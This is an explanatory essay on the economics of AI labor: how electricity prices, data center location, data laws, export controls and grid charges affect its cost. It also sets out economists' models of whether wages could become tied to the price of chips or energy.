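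A country with cheap power can in effect export it by selling tokens. In the middle case, a workday-equivalent takes 3 kilowatt-hours and sells for $11.88, so buyers pay about $4 for each kilowatt-hour used. But most of that money goes to chip makers and the company that owns the model, so a host country with neither keeps only a small part.

Suppose a call center in Manila pays an agent $15 a day, then replaces the agent with AI labor from abroad that costs $11.88 a day. The employer saves $3.12, the agent loses $15 and the foreign supplier receives $11.88. Moving the data center to the Philippines would do little to change this. At the costs in Epoch AI's model, about 25 cents of the price pays for electricity and 58 cents for buildings, land, staff and everything else apart from servers and networks. Even if local firms and workers received all of that money, it would be only 7% of the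 price.

The agent in Manila can therefore lose her job to a machine in Virginia, while a clerk who lives next to that machine keeps his. The clerk's risk depends on his tasks, his pay and his employer's plans. Living near a data center doesn't increase that risk, because an employer in Oregon can buy the same tokens at the same price.

However, some of the gains are concentrated in the regions that host the computing, which get construction work, some permanent jobs and any taxes they haven't waived. These gains go mostly to electricians, builders and local governments, and rarely to the people AI replaces.

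### Data laws and export controls

Laws can require companies to store data, and sometimes process it, in a particular place. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection unless the companies adopt approved safeguards. China requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large amounts of personal data to store that data in the country. India's central bank requires payment companies to store payment data only in India, although they may process it abroad if they then delete the foreign copy.

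These rules tie some AI labor to places with expensive power, but the added cost is small. A German employer who had to use a German data center would pay 20.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity instead of the Texas price of 6.1 cents. In the middle case, that adds about 44 cents to a workday-equivalent, far too little to protect an office job from AI. A rule that keeps data within the EU would still let the employer use a data center in Finland or Sweden.

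Some governments also want computing at home for strategic reasons. The EU plans to help pay for "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI processors. Nowicka cites an earlier warning from her institute, interface, that Europe was focusing too much on the supply of computing and too little on who would use it. Half-empty gigafactories would waste more of taxpayers' money than building in a country with high power prices would.

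Export controls have a stronger effect than data laws because they limit who can use the best chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries, and the distance hardly mattered. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access limits such rentals too, so a data center's location no longer determines whether a Chinese customer can use it.

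Chinese companies then have to do more of their computing with the chips they can buy or make at home. Suppose those chips cost the same per job but use twice as much electricity. At the Inner Mongolian price, the full cost of a job would rise by only about 7%. Inefficient chips are therefore affordable where power is cheap, provided the grid can supply twice as much of it. But if Chinese factories can't make enough chips, AI labor in China could be scarce and expensive even with plenty of cheap electricity.

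### Do data centers raise local power prices?

Data centers may raise the price of power for everybody else, even if that price has little effect on them. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centers contributed up to a quarter of the increase. That is at most 19 percentage points, so prices would have risen by at least 57% without them.

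Even that contribution is disputed. PJM, which runs the grid in much of this region, pays power plants both for the electricity they deliver and for being available in the future. The availability payment depends on forecasts of demand, so a forecast of many new data centers can raise prices before anyone builds them. Some industry observers blame flawed forecasts for the increases. They point to Texas, which has also attracted many data centers but relies less on forecasts. Prices there rose only about as much as the national average.

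ITIF, a think tank that opposes caps on data centers, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that data centers don't inherently raise household bills, because similar growth in demand has affected bills differently in different regions. But regions also differ in how much spare capacity they have, and new demand that does no harm on a grid with plenty of it can raise bills on a grid with little. Texas, for example, added a great deal of solar, wind and battery capacity as its demand grew, so its market rules may be only part of the reason that growth didn't push up bills more.

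Wholesale prices are also only part of a household's bill. According to murmurationstwo, PJM estimated that the higher availability payments raise household prices by 1.5–5%.

New demand can lower electricity bills because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a region's lines and substations cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for a fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that uses another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours lowers this to 8 cents if the existing lines can carry its power. If it needs new lines that cost more than $250 million a year, the fixed cost rises above 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and other customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

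A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky cites, found that states where electricity use grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use a large share of the power, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. Growing demand may have kept prices down by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity, but developers also chose states with cheap power and room on the grid, where prices might have stayed low anyway.

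A state's average power price across all customers can also fall without any customer's price falling. In 2024, Virginia's households paid 14.4 cents per kilowatt-hour and its commercial customers paid 8.7. Each new data center that pays the commercial rate lowers the state's average without lowering what households pay.

Comparing household prices alone avoids this problem. Murmurationstwo finds that these prices stayed roughly flat after inflation over five years in states where electricity use grew fast, including Virginia, Texas and Nevada. They rose most in states where use grew little, like California and New York, which had other costs such as protecting power lines from wildfires. The post is openly partisan about energy policy, but it lists its sources and concedes that data centers have begun to raise prices in the mid-Atlantic region.

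The pattern may be changing as spare capacity runs out. *Electric prices jump 9% year over year* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that utilities' average revenue per kilowatt-hour in February 2026 was 26.3% higher than a year earlier in Virginia and 21.9% higher in Ohio, the two largest increases in the country. Both states have had data center booms, but gas prices and grid spending were also rising, and one month is a short period to judge by. In August, mid-Atlantic wholesale prices were near the bottom of their range for the past year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), which extends the data through 2025, describes the effects of growing demand on prices as varied.

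### Moratoria and grid charges

Some of the strictest limits on new data centers are in Europe, and they have more to do with crowded grids than with household bills. Nowicka describes a de facto moratorium in Dublin until 2028 and says the Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively banned new connections until at least 2030.

Public opposition to data centers is growing in the United States. Murmurationstwo cites polling in which 70% of Americans opposed data center construction in their neighborhood and 43% called data centers a major reason for their rising energy bills. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has proposed a bill to hold data center operators responsible for higher energy prices.

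Regulators have mostly tried to make data centers pay for the grid instead of keeping them out. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Virginia's regulator approved minimum charges for the largest customers of the utility Dominion, starting in 2027. Without such rules, a utility might build lines for a data center that never opens and pass the cost on to its other customers.

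Serious developers can afford this, and many would gladly pay for new lines to connect a few months sooner. Minimum payments are harder on speculators who apply for power without a customer. By discouraging those applications, the rules could shorten the queue for everyone else.

Companies could also pay to keep household bills from rising. Murmurationstwo estimates this would cost $9–13 billion, or 2–3% of the $448 billion the largest technology companies invested in AI in 2025. For comparison, Jaffe reports that utilities entered 2026 with $14 billion in pending requests for rate increases, made for any reason.

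A local ban on new data centers can protect a region's grid, but it does little to protect office jobs there. An insurer in Dublin can replace its claims staff with AI labor from Sweden or Texas even if no one builds another data center in Ireland. AI labor would become scarcer for that insurer only if enough of the big host regions stopped building at about the same time, and each would give up tax revenue and construction work that its neighbors might welcome.

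## Could wages end up tied to the price of energy?

Wages could end up tied to the price of energy if AI could do every job and energy were the only limit on the amount of AI. Neither was true in 2026, when many jobs still included work that only people could do and chips made up most of the cost of AI labor. As long as chips are the limit, people can earn good money working alongside better machines, but if energy became the limit, they would have to bid against data centers for the energy they need to live.

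### Restrepo's wage equation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any valuable work given enough compute. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. His model starts with how much of each kind of work gets done:

work done = L + Q ÷ α

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute firms use for it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one person. If nobody knows how to automate the work, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for everything people do, including physical and social work, and that the world's compute grows without limit.

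Wages then settle at

wage = A × CEU

A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces, which in a competitive market equals the price of compute. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the highest α among the tasks a worker can do, since people earn the most on the tasks where they save the most compute.

Suppose a bookkeeper can enter invoices or settle disputes with clients. AI needs 2 chip-hours to do a day's worth of invoices, which is about what the middle case implies for a workday-equivalent. Assume it needs 20 for a day's worth of disputes, a made-up figure. The bookkeeper's CEU is 20, so she works on disputes. No employer will pay her more than what 20 chip-hours cost. If she asks for less, employers will hire bookkeepers instead of renting chips until her pay rises to that level.

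| Price of a chip-hour | What the price reflects | Her daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| $0.14 | Electricity alone | $2.80 |
| $2.02 | Full cost in Epoch AI's model | $40 |
| $8.92 | B200 rent in early December 2026 | $178 |

Energy enters the equation through the price of compute. At full cost, doubling the price of electricity would raise her wage only from $40 to $43. Her wage would follow the price of electricity closely only in the first row, where chips and buildings cost nothing. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy, because a robot's motors need power too.

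For some jobs, the equation gives only an upper limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy and science as examples. He calls the rest supplementary, and thinks it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Pay for that work stays below A × CEU, since firms would otherwise automate it.

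Labor's share of income shrinks even if nobody's pay falls. In an economy with 1,000 such bookkeepers and 20,000 chip-hours of compute a day, the bookkeepers' work saves another 20,000 chip-hours a day, so they earn half of all income. If compute grows to 2 million chip-hours a day and a chip-hour keeps its value, total income grows about fiftyfold. Each bookkeeper earns the same as before, but together they get about 1% of the total.

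Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn more than they did before AI. He reasons that a small group could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Competitive markets put people where they add the most, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much as they would inside it. But he concedes this argument fails if production also needs some other scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

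Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write in *Discussion*, their published comment on Restrepo's model, that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor to produce the model's results. They also consider the gains to workers "much less assured", partly because a lot of work is already automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

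How wages reach these levels depends on what holds AI back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay adjusts smoothly, but if the missing piece is an algorithm, pay can drop suddenly when someone develops it. For example, if a bookkeeper earned $250 a day because no program could settle disputes, their pay would fall to $178 when one appeared, or to $40 if compute sold at full cost.

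### Why compute can cost more than it takes to make

The A in the wage equation is compute's opportunity cost. In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a pace that doesn't depend on its price, so the model has no mechanism that moves the price toward the cost of production. Thompson and colleagues want future models to include companies' decisions about how much compute to build. In such a model, the scarcity rent would disappear as companies built more, and the bookkeeper's pay would fall from $178 to about $40.

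For decades people found new uses for computing more slowly than engineers made it cheaper. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell gave a pessimistic version of Moore's law: "every 18 months, the value of computation halves." Patel replied that this may no longer hold, since an H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. He attributed the increase to smarter models, which make an hour of compute more useful. Part of the increase must also come from the shortage of memory and finished data centers, and that shortage could end.

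### Smith's case for well-paid human work

The economics blogger Noah Smith has made the best-known argument that people could keep good jobs even if AI did everything better. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2026) reposts an essay from 2024 with a clarification. His argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least, even if somebody else is better at it. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

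Smith illustrates this with invented figures for a unit of compute and an hour of a doctor's time.

| | Value of a medical appointment | Value of electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, one unit of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor, one hour | $200 | Much less than $200 |

If the AI sees the patient, the world gains a $1,000 appointment but loses $2,000 of engineering. The AI should do the engineering and the doctor should see the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much as the doctor's. This is because there isn't enough compute for the AI to do both jobs, and the doctor doesn't need any compute.

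Many readers thought Smith was promising that everyone would have a good job. In the 2026 version, he explains that he meant only that this was possible. One reason it could happen, he says, is a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on how much energy and land data centers can use. He now writes that the danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy, leaving too little for human use."

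Horses show what can happen without such a limit. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their stables took up city land and their care took people's time. Once motor vehicles appeared, that land and time were worth more in other uses. Calories were getting cheaper, so feed wasn't the main problem. Smith thinks people would compete with AI for energy, and that AI's owners could bid the price of energy so high that others couldn't afford fuel or food. He compares this to the late nineteenth century, when cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine in India that killed millions.

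He doubts that energy will be the only limit. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he concludes that something else makes compute expensive to expand.

### How much would the doctor earn?

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. Restrepo points out that David Ricardo's original example of two countries trading two goods requires only one of them to specialize. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. An AI economy with enough compute would be in the same position as the large country.

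The same thing could happen to the doctor. As the supply of compute grows, engineering firms run out of projects worth $2,000 a unit. Once the next unit would earn only $900 there, it is worth more in medicine, so AI starts seeing patients too. An AI appointment then costs about $900, and the doctor, whose hour is worth a fifth as much, can charge $180. She still has work, but her pay now follows the wage equation, so if the value of a unit of compute falls to $50, she can charge only $10.

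Smith expects compute to stay valuable however much of it there is, because more AI makes society richer, and richer people spend more on whatever AI does best. In Restrepo's model, too, the value of compute levels off above zero, but that level could be $900 or $50. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post optimistic about wages, concedes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people enough to eat.

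The doctor's hour could also be worth less than a fifth of an AI appointment. Newman (2024) argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that patients won't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon succeeds more often, and that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. People may also get less out of valuable materials than AI would. Trammell told Patel that one slow or unreliable human step can lower the quality of everything a mostly automated firm makes.

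People may also lose access to good tools. *Wages under superintelligence* considers a world in which AI gets more out of every machine than a person would. AI can then outbid people for the use of machines, and people end up earning only what they can make with their bare hands. This could happen even if the number of machines grew quickly, because AI would outbid people for the new ones too.

Steve Newman's main objection, in a March 2024 email exchange published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, concerns the supply of chips. He asked why anyone who wanted the most output would accept a fixed amount of compute, when they could turn farmland into solar farms and use building materials for robots instead of houses. He also did not see how Rock's law would stop this, since companies could keep building the previous generation of chip factory. Smith answered "Yep" and said the outcome depended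 on technology.

Newman and Smith ended up agreeing on most of the logic. If something in nature limits the supply of AI, people will have plenty of work. A legal limit on data centers' energy could do the same, and sharing the wealth would make jobs less necessary. Without any of these, many people could become very poor. Newman doesn't expect a natural limit. Smith added that people would stay valuable anyway if they still had skills that AI lacked.

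### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Subsistence means the bare minimum a person needs to stay alive. His estimates cover only wages, and he expects that people could live well on investments, welfare or charity.

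His argument starts with a standard formula for the economy's output:

output = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Nᶜ

T is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (people and AI together), K is buildings and machines, and N is land, energy and anything else that investment can't increase. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is the output that one more worker adds. If the numbers of workers and machines both grow n-fold while N stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by

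(growth in technology) × n⁻ᶜ

Barnett sees two ways wages could fall. Soon after AGI arrives, companies might add AI workers faster than anyone can build the factories and railroads they need. But AI would also speed up invention, so he thinks wages could rise for many years. In the long run he expects invention to slow, because growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scarce land and energy would then hold wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

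Without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labor becomes scarce. AI workers would remove this floor. They would keep working as long as their output paid for their energy and upkeep, which might cost much less than keeping a person alive.

The size of the effect depends on c, which in this formula is the share of income that goes to the owners of land and energy. The table shows how much wages would fall if technology stood still.

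| Share of income going to land and energy | 1,000 times as many workers and machines | A million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −29% | −50% |
| 20% | −75% | −94% |

Probably the strongest objection to Barnett's 20-year figure is that natural resources earn only a small share of income today. If that share is 5%, a thousandfold increase in workers and machines would lower wages by less than a third, and a 41% improvement in technology would cancel the loss. If the number of AI workers doubled every year, a millionfold increase would take 20 years. Technology would have to double over that time to keep wages steady, which seems likely if AI is doing research.

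But the formula assumes that energy's share stays the same however scarce energy becomes. If nothing can replace energy, its share could climb from 5% toward 20% or more, and technology would have to improve much more to compensate. The objection is therefore stronger over 20 years than over 100.

Another reason for optimism, according to Restrepo, is that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But those gains could all go to landlords and power companies, which wouldn't help someone who owns nothing and rents a home.

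Wages could also escape the limit if customers wanted a person to do the work. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They paid much more for a one-of-a-kind print if a human had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human's print but the same amount for the AI's. For work like this, α is in effect infinite, because no amount of compute can make the artist human.

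Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, as in an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for sports, where the human struggle is the point. Trammell guesses that spending on human work will shrink as a share of income, because machines will keep providing new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian long ago predicting that rich people would tire of yogurt and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Even so, singers could earn a good living from a small share of a vastly larger economy.

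### Twenty watts for a brain, a hundred for a body

The less energy AI might eventually need, the lower wages could go. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the researcher considers AI that does a top professional's work on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Over eight hours, that AI would use 0.16 kilowatt-hours, or 1.3 cents of electricity. The middle case for today's AI is 3 kilowatt-hours, about 19 times as much. If chips kept doing 40% more work per joule each year, closing the gap would take about nine years. Nobody knows whether they can, but the brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible.

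Shulman then estimates how much of this labor the Earth could power. Capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet would give every person about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 brain-like AI systems or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body. If the AI systems worked around the clock and each earned $100 an hour, a wage many American professionals earn, their work would be worth about $44 billion a year per person.

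Nobody could sell that much labor at today's prices. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of a piece of toast. A person who made a living selling legal advice would then struggle to afford food.

A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. In the middle case, AI already uses only slightly more energy for a day's work than the worker's body uses in 24 hours, and in the low case it uses a quarter as much. But people also use energy for heating, transport and manufactured goods. Shulman puts humanity's energy use in the thousands of watts per person. At 2,000 watts, each person would use 48 kilowatt-hours a day.

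To see what this means for wages, suppose that energy is the only cost of both AI labor and living. AI needs e kilowatt-hours for a day's work, a person needs h kilowatt-hours to live for a day, and a kilowatt-hour costs p. Then

wage = p × e

cost of living = p × h

The wage covers the cost of living only if e is at least as large as h. Cheaper power wouldn't help, because it would lower the cost of living and the wage by the same percentage.

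| Energy AI needs for a day's work | Would the wage buy 2.4 kWh, the energy a body uses? | Would it buy 48 kWh? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kWh (high case) | Yes | No |
| 3 kWh (middle case) | Barely | No |
| 0.6 kWh (low case) | No | No |
| 0.16 kWh (brain-like AI) | No | No |

Even a "yes" in the middle column is too generous, because growing, transporting and cooking food takes more energy than the food contains. More efficient AI leaves a worker in this economy worse off, because the wage buys only as much energy as a machine would use for the same work.

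An economy with a million watts per person could easily feed everyone, since 2,000 watts each would be 0.2% of the total. People would go hungry only if the owners of the energy kept it for themselves and governments allowed it. In his emails, Smith suggested nationalizing natural resources and paying everyone a share of the proceeds, as Alaska does with its oil money.

### Why it matters whether chips or energy run short

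The table shows what happens to the bookkeeper, whose work saves 20 chip-hours a day, if demand for AI labor jumps. In the last column, chips and buildings are free, so her work is worth only the 34 kilowatt-hours those chip-hours would use. In both columns, she uses 48 kilowatt-hours a day to live.

| | Chips are scarce | Energy is scarce and chips are free |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes more expensive | Chip-hours, from $2.02 to $8.92 | Electricity, from 8.34 to 83.4 cents per kWh |
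| Her daily pay | Rises from $40 to $178 | Rises from $2.80 to $28 |
| Her daily energy costs | Stay at $4 | Rise from $4 to $40 |
| What she has left | Rises from $36 to $174 | Falls from −$1.20 to −$12 |

When chips are scarce, the bookkeeper gains because she can do the work of expensive chips that she doesn't need herself, although anything made with AI labor also costs her more. When energy is scarce, her pay rises with the price of energy, but she has to buy more energy than her work saves. Both columns assume that AI can do her whole job. If it can't, she may earn far more than the compute would cost.

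Chips were still the tighter limit in the most recent data. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI produced about 125 tokens per person per day in 2024, when energy supplies would have allowed 44,500, and concludes that the limit was installed hardware. That comparison ignores the years a data center may wait for a grid connection. For workers, though, a shortage of connections is more like a shortage of chips than a shortage of energy, as long as it doesn't raise household power bills, because it limits the supply of AI without taking anything from people. It becomes an energy shortage when data centers and households start bidding for electricity from the same power plants.

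The chip shortage might not last long once AI could do most jobs. Shulman points out that a professional on $100 an hour earns the price of an H100, about $30,000, in 300 hours. If a chip could do that person's work, it would pay for itself in less than two weeks of running nonstop, and investors would order as many as factories could make. They could even pay prices high enough to recover the cost of new factories in a single year. The chip maker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much to recover all of that in one year. If the price of an H100 rose by the same factor, it would still pay for itself in a month.

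That calculation supports Newman over Smith, but it uses today's wages. As chips multiplied, the price of AI labor would fall and each new chip would take longer to pay for itself. Investors would stop adding chips once a new chip would no longer earn back its full cost, which could happen long before energy ran out.

Physical work may keep compute scarce for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model to reflect that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, can take enormous amounts of computation. If these tasks take enough computation, people keep doing essential physical work for a long time, or forever if the world's compute stops growing. A bricklayer might then have a much higher CEU than a lawyer.

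Smith and Newman both thought a legal limit on data centers' energy use would protect jobs. Such a limit would stop data centers from taking the power that people need, but it wouldn't keep AI labor scarce for long if chips went on doing 40% more work per joule each year. Suppose governments had frozen AI's electricity use at its 2025 level of 155 terawatt-hours and all of it went to AI labor. In the middle case, that would power the equivalent of up to 207 million full-time workers. Ten years later, the same electricity would power the equivalent of up to 6 billion, more than the world's workforce.
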